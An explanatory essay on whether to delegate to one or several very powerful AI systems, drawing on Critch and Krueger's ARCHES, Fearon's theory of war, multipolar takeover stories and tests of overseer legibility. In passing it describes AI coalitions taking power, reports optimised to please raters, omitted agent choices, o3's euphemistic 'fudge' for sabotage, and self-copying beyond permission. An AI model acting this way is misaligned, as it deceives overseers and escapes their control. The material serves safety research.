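# Delegating to one powerful AI system or to several

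## What does it mean to delegate to one AI system or to several?

Delegating to AI means giving one or more AI systems responsibility for a task. A company delegates when it lets a program answer its customers, and a hospital does when it lets one schedule its operating rooms. As AI systems become more capable, people can hand over larger tasks and check less of the work. Whether one system does the whole task or several divide it and interact with one another hardly matters for small jobs, but it matters more for these larger ones. For very powerful systems, some researchers expect several to keep one another in check, while others expect their interactions to become too tangled for anyone to follow.

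Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Andrew Critch, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, described 29 lines of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They sorted most of them by the number of people delegating and the number of AI systems those people delegate to.

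They preferred "delegation" to the more common term "alignment", which refers to making an AI system behave in accordance with someone's values. "Delegation" keeps the responsibility with people and implies nothing about whether an AI system has a point of view. The word also still works when there are several systems. If three systems serve a city, "aligned" could mean that each does what its own operator wants, or that the three together do what the city wants, and the first could be true without the second.

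### The four cases

Take a city that hands over its power grid. Someone has to match generation to demand from minute to minute, route electricity around broken lines, and decide whom to cut off when there is too little. Critch and Krueger distinguish four ways to delegate such a job, and in their labels the number of people always comes first:

- *Single/single*: one person or institution delegates to one system. The city's electricity department gives a single AI system the entire job.
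- *Single/multi*: one delegates to several. The department gives the forecasting of demand to one system, the switching of lines to a second and the dispatch of repair crews to a third.
- *Multi/single*: several delegate to one. The city, two neighbouring towns and a private power company share a grid, and all four instruct the same system.
- *Multi/multi*: several delegate to several. Each of those four parties runs its own system, and the systems meet on the same wires.

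In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch traced the labels to a 2018 Berkeley course where students kept switching between the four situations without noticing. This is easy to do because "the AI that runs the grid" could describe any of them. An arrangement is multi-delegate whenever people rely on two or more systems, whether those people have one set of wishes or many.

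An institution can count as a single stakeholder only if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when that holds. The electricity department probably qualifies on an ordinary day, when everybody in it wants to keep the power on. In a heat wave, the engineers may want to cut off districts in rotation while the finance office wants to spare the largest customers, and the system then in effect receives instructions from two stakeholders. The developers of a powerful system can also split. If they were never confident of success, they may not have agreed what to do with the system, and may fall out once they have it. The number of systems can change too, because developers have reasons to sell copies and rivals have reasons to imitate them, so any label for an arrangement describes it only at a particular time.

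### Comprehension, instruction and control

Successful delegation, on Critch and Krueger's account, depends on three human abilities.

Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Before the engineers hand over the grid, they should know how the system will respond to a storm that brings down two main lines at once. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, for instance to prioritize power for hospitals over factories. People can instruct it through code, records of past decisions or typed commands, and part of the skill is knowing which to use for what. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. Critch described control to the Future of Life Institute as taking back the delegation.

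Critch and Krueger treat shutting down a system separately from other instructions because its purpose is to override all of them, including any the system has misread.

To control an AI system that runs its power grid, a city needs an off switch, a decision about who may use it, and somebody ready to take over. If the operators have forgotten how to balance the load by hand, switching the system off causes the blackout they wanted to prevent. Too much obedience is also dangerous. Critch and Krueger imagine a system that defers to one person's decision to shut down a city's grid, and many people suffer or die as a result.

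All three abilities become harder to define as the number of people or systems grows. Do four grid owners understand their shared system once each of them does, or must they also be able to hold a productive meeting about it? Critch raised that question in the interview and left it open. With several systems, people must also understand how the systems affect one another. For example, the forecasting system might learn to overstate demand because the switching system ignores small warnings. An engineer could examine either system alone and find nothing odd.

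### Prepotent systems

People can learn from most failures of delegation. If two systems clash and black out part of a city, engineers can study the logs and improve the next version. Critch and Krueger are concerned with AI systems and technologies too powerful for this approach to work, which they call *prepotent*. Deploying a prepotent system or technology would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In addition, no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try. Redirecting the transformation does not count as stopping it.

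The second condition is the more restrictive one. Critch's example for the Future of Life Institute was an AI door-to-door salesman that covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels, ends the need for fossil fuels and upsets relations among states. The system would be transformative, but people could stop it by not answering the door.

A system can become prepotent without surpassing people at everything. Critch and Krueger name three capabilities, any one of which might be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than civilisation can respond, and manipulating nations into ceding control of their resources. Similarly, a virus can destroy a far more intelligent organism because it only has to get past the immune system. A system can also become prepotent after its release without its developers expecting it.

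A prepotent system is not harmful by definition, and Critch granted in the interview that one might look after everybody. The case for expecting harm rests on how little variation human bodies tolerate. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can operate under the sea or on Mars. An unstoppable transformation that nobody has steered with human survival in mind would therefore probably create conditions in which people can't live. This argument is about systems built without such care, and Critch and Krueger expressly decline to answer the important question of how much care would be enough.

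A near-prepotent system is close to this level. People could still stop it, but perhaps only with great difficulty. The number of systems matters most when they are near-prepotent, for two reasons. The first is that an error could kill everyone and leave no one to correct it, whereas a city can recover from a blackout caused by two conflicting systems.

A group of AI systems can also become impossible for people to stop, even if they could stop any one of its members. Critch and Krueger describe automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade with one another until they can sustain an economy without human workers or customers. People might be able to close any one of these companies but not stop the whole, and no single developer would be responsible for it. Safety then depends on what the systems do to the world together, which an inspection of each one could miss. This is the background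 to the proposal that humanity should build at most one very powerful system if it cannot arrange the relationships among several in a way that people can see to be safe.

### Counting systems

Limiting delegation to one AI system requires a way to count systems, and the word "system" does not provide one. Critch and Krueger use "system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, so the three programs on the city's grid can be counted as one system or three. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that one could even regard all the self-driving cars in the world as one big system.

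Critch and Krueger count AI systems using a test they call *operational separation*. AI systems are operationally separated if they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, and if a lot of information flows among each unit's own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world) but relatively little flows to the other units. The city has one system if the forecasting, switching and repair programs all work from one shared memory and update it thousands of times a second, but three if each program keeps its own data and sends the others a brief message every few minutes. Calling those three a single agent would hide the work of dividing duties among them and deciding how much freedom each should have.

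The test doesn't depend on who built or owns the programs, so two rivals' programs would count as one system if they were connected closely enough. Whether programs count as one system is also a matter of degree, because "relatively little" has no numerical threshold.

The question is hardest to answer when the systems are copies of one model. A model here is a set of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the AI responds. Once a company has the weights, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. If the city installs a copy of one language model at each of a thousand substations, has it delegated to one system or to a thousand?

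*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which entity in a language model might be a mind. What counts as one AI system is a different question, but the candidates are the same: the model itself, the physical hardware that runs it, the "virtual instance" (the model as it runs in one conversation), and the "thread", which continues even if the provider switches models partway through. Hardware is a poor way to count systems, since one conversation can pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once.

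The virtual instance suits the test of operational separation much better. Within a conversation, a language model keeps internal results from every earlier piece of text and uses them to process each new one. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, 64,000 separate streams of this information feed into each prediction by the 101st piece of text. Copies at different substations would have no such link and could at most send each other messages. By this test the city has a thousand systems, because far more information flows within each copy than between copies.

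Yet all thousand copies have the same weights, and therefore the same flaws. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one copy of a small model handed its work to a second copy. Both copies failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. The handover could explain some of this overlap, because the second copy inherits the first one's mistakes. But replacing one copy with a different model weakened the link between their failures, both in the handover and in two other arrangements of agents, so the shared model accounts for at least part of it. The exact figure applies only to that small model, but shared weights would be expected to make failures overlap in other models too. A copy set to check another copy may therefore miss the same error.

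Even outside deliberate fleets, a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Buying models from different companies only partly helps, because those models also give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes.

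Lawyers have a reason to count AI systems differently, by their goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, which leads the home network to use a defence contractor's network without permission. They would use the copies' goals to decide whether the law faces one agent or seventeen. If the copies have separate goals, a penalty on one does nothing to deter the rest; if they share a goal, one copy can take the blame while the others carry on. But two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, so goals are harder to observe than operational separation, which rests on something an engineer can measure.

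There may be no single correct way to count AI systems. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) finds several coherent ways to draw an AI's boundary, including around the instance, the model or the persona it presents. Critch and Krueger allow that sameness may have to be a matter of degree for copies with small variations. The city's engineers can manage without a single correct count if they know why they are counting. A thousand copies, each told to protect its own district, count as a thousand systems in a power shortage because they may work against one another. The same copies count as close to one system when an engineer wants to know how many independent faults would bring down the whole grid.

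## Why might humanity want at most one very powerful AI system?

Critch and Krueger's fifteenth research direction is to classify the relationships among AI systems and detect them as they form. They suggest that if the relationships among near-prepotent systems begin to look "too complex to arrange in a manner that is legibly safe for humanity", researchers could press for a policy of developing at most one such system. Several systems that happened to be safe would not be enough, because overseers would have to be able to tell that they were safe.

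In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People should deploy several very powerful AI systems only if overseers understand the relationships among them well enough to be confident that humans can survive what the group does as a whole.
2. Those relationships may prove too complex for anyone to arrange in a legibly safe way.
3. A single system has no relationships with other systems for overseers to understand.
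4. So if the relationships do prove too complex, humanity should develop at most one very powerful system, or none if one system cannot serve many people.

Critch and Krueger don't state premise 3, but the conclusion depends on it. If a single system raised the same difficulty, reducing the number of systems to one would not help.

This argument applies if research suggests that the relationships between near-prepotent systems would be unmanageable. If they look manageable, Critch and Krueger write, the systems might keep one another in check, and the research would help people make a world with several of them safer. They don't predict which result will occur. They value an unfavourable result mainly because it would warn developers before they had gone far towards a world of many powerful systems.

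### Are the premises true?

The example of a war shows why premise 1 is plausible. Suppose two hostile development teams each deploy an AI system, and the fighting between the systems leaves the Earth uninhabitable. An inspector who examined either system alone might have found an effective weapon that obeyed its owner. Critch and Krueger conclude that an institution running several powerful systems must understand how those systems will relate to one another, and that separate developers must together keep track of how their systems interact.

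Still, people can sometimes be confident about a whole system without knowing how its parts interact. For example, a city can fit every power line with a breaker that trips at a fixed current, regardless of how its forecasting and switching programs interact. The breaker protects the city as long as the programs can't bypass it or persuade an engineer to raise the limit. It is reasonable to assume this of ordinary grid software, but not of a system that could manipulate nations, so premise 1 is much more convincing for near-prepotent systems than for weaker ones.

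Critch and Krueger want the deploying institution to be confident that the group would *never* become unsurvivable. They cite Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents", which implies that people should expect catastrophic failures by default in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled. They also cite studies of high-reliability organisations, which suggest that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident. But those studies cover only decades, and a prepotent system would have to stay safe indefinitely.

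Whether Premise 2 holds is a question for experiment and theory, and the answer isn't obvious. Critch and Krueger illustrate this with an office example. Alice insists on reading the weekly newsletter before Bob sends it out, and Bob thinks the step is unnecessary. Alice may doubt Bob's judgement or his loyalty to the company, or she may trust him completely and want everyone else to know that she has approved the text, even though the two might look like rivals. The same behaviour fits several relationships, and the labels "cooperative" and "competitive" are too crude to distinguish them.

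When Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020, much of the relevant work consisted of experiments in which pairs of learning programs played simple games. They warned that building systems first and studying their relationships afterwards would become less safe as the systems grew stronger, and they wanted a theory, probably drawn from game theory or economics, that would carry over to new kinds of AI. But the lack of such a theory doesn't establish premise 2. People can arrange many of the relationships between systems and need not accept whatever arises. A road junction with traffic lights is easier to predict than one without, since the lights rule out most of the ways drivers could surprise one another. To establish premise 2, someone would have to show that no workable set of rules makes a group of powerful systems simple enough to follow, which is a much stronger claim than that unregulated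 groups do surprising things.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. A single system has no others to interact with, but its internal workings may be just as hard to understand. Critch and Krueger point out that a computer can in principle keep a perfect log of every internal state of an AI system. How much of that log people can understand will depend on the success of transparency research.

Merging systems can even make problems harder to detect. When the forecasting program that learned to overstate demand is separate from the switching program, an engineer can compare the forecasts sent with the actions taken. If the city rebuilds the two as one tightly integrated system, the overstatement may persist as a pattern in millions of internal numbers, with no message for anyone to read.

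Critch and Krueger expect that limits on communication between processors will force large future computer systems into operational separation at some scale. A very powerful AI system would probably run on many machines, so it might count as several systems by the test of operational separation. Read strictly, the conclusion that humanity should want at most one very powerful system would then rule out nearly all of them, including those that its supporters would call one system.

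A weaker version of premise 3 still holds despite these objections. A developer that builds all the parts decides how they relate, can read the records on both sides of every link, and can change the parts together. Rival developers can rarely do any of this with each other's systems. On this reading, "one system" means one design under one authority, however many machines run it. Its advantage over several systems is then a matter of degree, and it disappears if the developer doesn't examine the information it can access.

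### Who has to prove what?

The research might also be inconclusive. Critch and Krueger give advice for when the relationships look too complex and for when they look manageable, but not for when nobody can tell. One option is a *single-system default*, under which humanity would develop at most one very powerful system unless someone shows that several would be legibly safe. This goes further than Critch and Krueger do, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want several.

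The main argument for defaulting to at most one very powerful AI system is that wrongly trusting a group of them could be worse than wrongly holding the group back. Humanity may die out if it trusts a group of unsafe systems that it can't stop, whereas if it holds back a group that would have been safe, it loses some benefits for a while and can add the other systems later. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it isn't reasonable to presume that the group is safe in the meantime.

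All of this also applies to a single prepotent system. It could end human life through one undetected flaw, with no other system to resist it. Critch and Krueger say that without a rigorous theory of global human safety, it is difficult to tell how much risk any particular system presents. The default requires one kind of mistake to be worse than the other, which is therefore true only if overseers have better grounds for trusting the one system than for trusting the group.

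Even if a group of AI systems is harder to understand than a single system, whether people should prefer the single system depends on how they choose under uncertainty. Suppose experts agree that a single system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, but their estimates for a group are spread evenly between 1% and 15% because nobody can follow the relationships between its members. Someone who goes by the average estimate, 8%, will prefer the group, while someone who guards against the worst case, 15%, will prefer the single system. The difficulty of understanding the group makes its risk harder to estimate, but not necessarily higher. The argument for one system therefore needs a further principle, that people should not stake their survival on a risk they can't estimate.

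That principle is reasonable, but it favors having no such system over having one. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone should attempt prepotent AI when people could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent. Supporters of building one very powerful system therefore have to name something that only such a system could do. The most promising candidate is protection against other catastrophes. Critch and Krueger note that safe and powerful AI could automate many preventive measures.

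### A forecast and a national project

The argument for wanting at most one very powerful AI system is easily confused with the forecast that a single system will win whatever anyone decides. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, describes this forecast, which he calls "AI monotheism", in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk. One system improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself further, and ends up with all the power. The result is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Millidge thinks this outcome is fairly unlikely because it requires returns to intelligence that don't shrink as intelligence grows, and most real-world returns do shrink.

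If the forecast is right, nobody needs a policy to limit the number of systems, and the outcome depends on how well people have built the winning system. The legibility argument matters most if the forecast is wrong, because several systems will then exist unless people prevent it. Someone can consistently believe that one system would be best and that many will be built.

A single national project is also a separate proposal from a single AI system. If a government merged its country's AI developers into one organisation, it would settle who builds the systems there. But that organisation could still run thousands of operationally separated copies, and those copies could encounter a foreign rival's systems. An international body could also build one system without any country having a national project. The usual reasons for merging developers, such as guarding secrets or winning a race,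 don't depend on whether anyone can follow the relationships among AI systems.

### Conflict between systems

Legibility aside, people might prefer one system because several could fight each other. Critch and Krueger consider wars that AI systems wage for hostile developers, and wars that no developer intended or expected. They suggest other AI systems might detect a violent relationship and enforce peace, or developers might receive a warning in time to recall their systems.

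War between very capable systems may seem odd, because it destroys things that both sides want. Two intelligent parties should be able to predict the result, divide the spoils accordingly and avoid the damage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines this puzzle for states. In a simple case, two parties have $100 to divide. Each can refuse to bargain and fight instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

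The same reasoning holds in general. Let *p* be the chance that party A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the harm war would do to A and B, as fractions of the value of what is at stake. If neither party likes gambling for its own sake, any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than fighting. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so a more harmful war leaves more room for agreement. Fearon considers two explanations convincing for why rational parties might miss such a settlement even though one always exists.

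One is private information. If each side is certain that it would win, war looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. They could compare their evidence, but each gains by bluffing or hiding evidence. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan couldn't correct them, because the Russians would have dismissed any claim of strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

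The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides know of a good settlement but neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 case, if whoever strikes first wins three times out of four, a surprise attack is worth $55 to each side, and no split gives both of them that much. In general, no settlement is stable when A's chance of winning by striking first exceeds its chance after being struck first by more than *a* + *b*. Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, since the loser won't be there for the next round. Fearon doubts that this problem has often been enough to cause a war by itself. He thinks the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of stable settlements until some other problem eliminates the rest.

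Commitment also fails when power is shifting. Suppose A and B share a yearly income, and the winner of a war would take all of it permanently. Both value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth ten years of income. B would have a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 40% chance from next year onwards, and the war would cost B two years' income. Fighting now is therefore worth 7 − 2 = 5 to B. Fighting next year would be worth only 4 − 2 = 2, so if B waits, A will use its new strength to cut B's share to a fifth, the least B would accept without a fight. Even if A hands over all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B. B attacks, although neither side has misjudged the other. A would gladly promise to be generous later, but B couldn't believe the promise.

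Fearon allows that a prize nobody can divide could be another cause, but finds this less convincing. Robert Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that such cases are really commitment problems too.

Several of these conditions could be worse among AI systems than among states. An army takes years to double in size, but the owner of an AI system can add copies as fast as it can find computers, so power could shift very quickly. The harm from a war may also fall on parties who did not choose it. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, but machines that need neither farmland nor breathable air could be in the position of those leaders. In his formula, only the warring parties' own losses create room for agreement. A war that humans could not survive might do the AI systems little harm, which would leave them little room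 for agreement.

In other respects AI systems might do better than states. Critch and Krueger report that programs able to read each other's source code can reach some cooperative outcomes that are impossible when their code is private. A readable program could show how strong it is and prove that it will keep a bargain, which would ease both of Fearon's problems. This would require AI systems that other systems can interpret, and owners willing to reveal them to a rival. Critch and Krueger add that mutual transparency makes some hostile outcomes possible.

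Peace among AI systems might not help people. Critch and Krueger's other case is an unexpected coalition of AI systems, which could take power from humanity without any fighting. For instance, systems that cooperated better than their developers foresaw might bargain as a bloc with states or powerful corporations. Methods that let AI systems trust one another would make wars less likely but coalitions easier to form, which is why Critch and Krueger worry about coordination methods that leave humans out. A single system would have no other AI system to fight or ally with, although it might still act against people on its own.

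People can reduce the danger of war without reducing the number of AI systems to one. The gunslingers in Fearon's model could live in peace if they had what he calls "an effective sheriff". In a well-ordered state, the government's threat of punishment makes organised violence very dangerous for anyone who tries it. AI systems under such a government start out with a sheriff, while states have none in their dealings with one another. But this reply assumes that the government, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, remains stronger than any system it has to restrain.

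Technology that favours defence would also help. If a surprise attack in the $100 case has a one in four chance of success, it is worth only $5, and almost any division will keep the peace. Developers could work towards this by protecting data centres and power supplies so that no first strike is decisive. Nobody knows whether near-prepotent technology will favour attackers or defenders, and much of the case for fearing several systems depends on the answer.

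Institutions also have to act in time. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as an example for optimists. Countries agreed to it in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their example for pessimists is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing trading programs helped cause within a single day. Law works well for conflicts that develop as slowly as the ozone problem. For faster ones, people would have to agree on the rules beforehand and build enforcement into the systems or the networks that connect them.

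The transition to a single powerful system may itself be dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory of war to states and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant before one of them develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Commitment problems account for most of that risk. A country that expects to face the owner of the only such system may prefer to fight while it can. Supporters of a single system would need to give everyone outside the project a believable assurance about how the system's owners will use it.

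### Competition and human interests

Several systems could also harm people by competing, even if they never fought or conspired. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a set of stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person, company or machine is the cause.

The main story, "The Production Web", begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff. Companies that automate slowly fall behind, so the rest automate faster. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. They stop using banks that can't keep up, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Consumers receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard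 to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their survival, the factories are well defended and everybody depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch then retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks automating instead of being left behind, and the ending is the same. In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and begin to boom. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs or decline. In a much faster version, dozens of automated organisations are trading in a digital currency by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. In the second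 year, three of them start covering the planet with factories that build more factories.

Critch calls what these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues when somebody interferes with a participant and in which it matters little who plays which part. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone may lead and a person who wanders off will come back. If competition works like this, repairing or shutting down one AI system will not stop the competition, because another system will take over the role. Critch therefore recommends both building AI systems with strong preferences against pushing humans aside and reducing the competitive pressure on the companies that use them.

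One objection to the stories is that the companies' AI systems have already failed their owners. Shareholders need oxygen, so a system that served them would spend whatever was necessary to preserve it and would warn them long before it ran out. On this view, the fault lies in the individual systems, and a world with only one system would have the same problem if that system were badly made.

A defender of the stories can answer that owners may give up this protection themselves. Suppose a company's AI consults the board before each major decision, which makes it slower than its rivals, so the board tells it to consult less. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the consultations, but a board that is alone in keeping them loses business. This is another commitment problem, with market share at stake instead of territory. It makes the stories more plausible, though thousands of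 owners and governments would still have to keep giving up the protection after the danger has become clear.

The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose that companies' growth rates are proportional to the share of income they reinvest. The average company reinvests 99%, while one company reinvests 95% and spends the 4% difference on human welfare. By the time the whole economy has grown ten-thousandfold, the more generous company still has about 69% of its original share of the economy. At that rate, competition would take a very long time to eliminate care for human interests. It could do so quickly if care were far more expensive, or if a small lead allowed one competitor to seize what the others own. Whether a small lead would allow this depends again on the law and on whether attack is easier than defence.

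In his talk, Millidge raises a more basic challenge, that competition also produces cooperation. His first example is plankton, which compete about as fiercely as anything alive yet remain enormously diverse. No single species has taken over, partly because a very successful one puts pressure on all the others to evolve ways of countering it. Millidge argues that human kindness and friendship came from the same kind of competition, because people who form a group can defeat people who fight alone. Anger at cheats helps hold the group together. He suggests that competing AI systems might develop similar values for similar reasons.

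He attaches conditions to this hope:

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from trade with one another.
- Cheating is possible, and the agents have to develop ways of preventing it.
- They remember past dealings, and reputations spread.
- They can communicate well enough to negotiate.
- They can't calculate exactly when betrayal would pay, and so rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

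Millidge lists ways in which AI systems might fail to meet these conditions. One system might become far stronger than the rest, though he notes that being stronger than any other system is very different from being stronger than all the others combined. Systems might merge instead of trading. They might also be able to work out the best moment to betray each other, in which case they would cooperate without having anything people would recognise as values.

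AI systems of roughly equal power might treat one another decently, but this may not extend to people. People facing much more powerful systems might have little to offer in trade and little ability to punish them. Humans are on good terms with one another and still farm animals. Similarly, Millidge's mechanism could produce a flourishing society of AI systems that has no place for humanity, so people would need some other protection, such as legal rights that the AI systems themselves had reasons to uphold.

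People also disagree about the values. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's talk replied that evolution could have solved the same problems with very different drives, and that social, tool-using creatures might have instincts as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, published on LessWrong in 2026, takes a position between the two. If someone picked highly intelligent agents at random from all possible designs and made them compete, ruthless strategies would probably win and humanity would be doomed. But developers are likely to try only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, because training is expensive and each model builds on earlier ones. Competition would then start among systems that resemble today's models, which is encouraging if those models care about people and later competition doesn't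 make their successors very different from them.

Law can slow that drift. If a rule makes every company bear the cost of protecting people, no company gains an advantage by failing to protect them. Critch endorses a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition among regulators, which would let regulation improve as quickly as the technology. He also mentions work showing that competitors have sometimes raced towards higher standards. His story about the automated banks shows how such rules could fail if a single country relaxes them and draws business away from the others. The rules would have to cover every country able to host very powerful systems, which would be easier to arrange if only a few countries had the necessary computers.

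## What must overseers be able to see in a group of AI systems?

Regulators can enforce rules on AI systems only if they can find out what those systems are doing. This also matters for the argument for building at most one very powerful system, which applies when nobody can arrange the relationships among several systems in a "legibly safe" way. To use that argument, people need to know what legibility is and how to check for it.

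A group of AI systems is *legible* if its overseers can tell, accurately and in time to act, what the systems are doing and how they affect one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes legibility, which lets people understand an AI agent's actions, from auditability, which lets people reconstruct them. Good records alone don't make a group legible, since a city might store every message that its power-grid programs exchanged in a year and still not know why they cut power to a hospital.

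### Members, messages, relationships and the aggregate

The Singapore definition concerns the decisions of one agent. The overseers of a group have four kinds of thing to understand:

- A *member* is one of the AI systems. Engineers understand the forecasting program if they know what it will predict on an unusually cold morning.
- A *message* is whatever one system sends to another, such as a forecast that demand will rise by 5% at six o'clock.
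- A *relationship* is a lasting pattern in how systems affect one another. If the forecasting program overstates demand because the switching program ignores small warnings, no single message reveals it. An engineer would have to compare many forecasts with the demand that followed.
- *Aggregate behaviour* is what the whole group does to the city, such as how often the lights go out and in which districts.

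Overseers may understand each AI system in a group and still not see what the group is doing. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that someone with a harmful goal can split it into tasks that each look harmless. The purpose then appears only when the results are combined.

Existing oversight methods mostly examine individual AI systems and the messages between them. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 summary from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four places where overseers can look: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions in the outside world, and its communication with other systems. Overseers have to infer the relationships between systems from these, and they can often judge the group's combined effects better by measuring them directly in the world.

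### Four tests of legibility

Legibility becomes testable if overseers have to do something with their understanding. Four abilities seem necessary.

**Overseers must be able to predict what the group will do.** Before a drill in which two main lines fail, the engineers write down how they expect the programs to respond and how sure they are. Over many drills, predictions made with 90% confidence should come true about 90% of the time. The predictions have to be about the group, because an engineer could predict each program's response correctly and still be wrong about whether there will be a blackout.

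Overseers must be able to trace an outcome to its source. If a tester secretly feeds one program a false temperature reading, for example, investigators should be able to work back from the damage to that reading. Separate records can prevent this. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that each log their decisions in separate databases. Nothing in those logs links the first agent's decision to the second agent's input, so investigators have a record of every decision but can't put them in order.

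Overseers must be able to notice when a relationship between systems changes. To check this, the tester makes the switching program ignore one district's forecasts and measures how long the overseers take to notice. They need to know the normal pattern, so somebody must have studied the relationship before it changed.

**Stepping in before harm is done.** Overseers must be able to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the group causes serious harm. Suppose a fault will black out the city in 20 minutes. The engineers notice it after 5 minutes, take 10 more to reach the person with authority to act, and need another 15 to take over by hand. They finish 10 minutes too late, even if they understand the fault perfectly. They could train for a faster takeover, or limit how quickly the programs may shift power between lines.

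How much each test matters depends on the stakes. Tracing is very useful for ordinary grid software, because engineers can fix the fault before the next storm. It is much less useful for near-prepotent systems, because a failure might leave no one to investigate it. Overseers of those systems would have to rely on prediction and early intervention, and could practise tracing only on small failures.

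### Why a clear report may be inaccurate

The overseers of a large group of AI systems will mostly read reports, and they can easily mistake a clear report for a correct one. Critch and Krueger warn that designers could deceive people by accident if they optimise for human satisfaction with a system's messages instead of the accuracy of what people learn from them.

Suppose engineers rate the grid's daily reports and the reporting program learns from the ratings. The engineers give high ratings to reports that name a cause, such as ice on line 4, and low ratings to reports that list the cause as unknown, even when that is true. The program will learn to name a cause every time, although nobody wanted it to deceive anyone.

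A report can also be true and still mislead by leaving something out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitors can find the important choices that an agent made during a long task but didn't point out to the user. An agent may also use words in misleading ways. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) reports that researchers found o3, an OpenAI model, consistently using words like "fudge" in its written reasoning to mean "sabotage". A person reading that reasoning would underestimate what it described.

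People are not good at catching such errors. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that caused no obvious failure. Participants often missed the hidden defects yet felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Programming is one of the easier kinds of work to check, because a person can run the program.

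Overseers therefore can't measure legibility by how confident they feel. Testers can measure it by staging events whose causes they know and counting how many the reports explain correctly. Overseers can also compare reports with evidence that the reporting system did not produce, such as readings from customers' meters.

### Models of coordination

Critch and Krueger propose several lines of research that would make groups of AI systems easier to understand. One of these, their thirteenth research direction, is a mathematical theory of how such a group coordinates. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a comparable theory for a single decision-maker in the 1940s. In it, a consistent agent acts as if it were choosing whatever has the highest expected value, given its beliefs. Critch and Krueger want a counterpart for groups that serve one goal. It would have to represent the members'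 communications and their norms, which are rules that each member follows for the group's sake even when breaking one seems useful.

They suggest starting from a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, each system observes only part of the world's state and chooses an action using only what it has observed so far. The actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the group receives a single reward. The problem is to find a set of strategies, one for each system, that gives the highest expected total reward.

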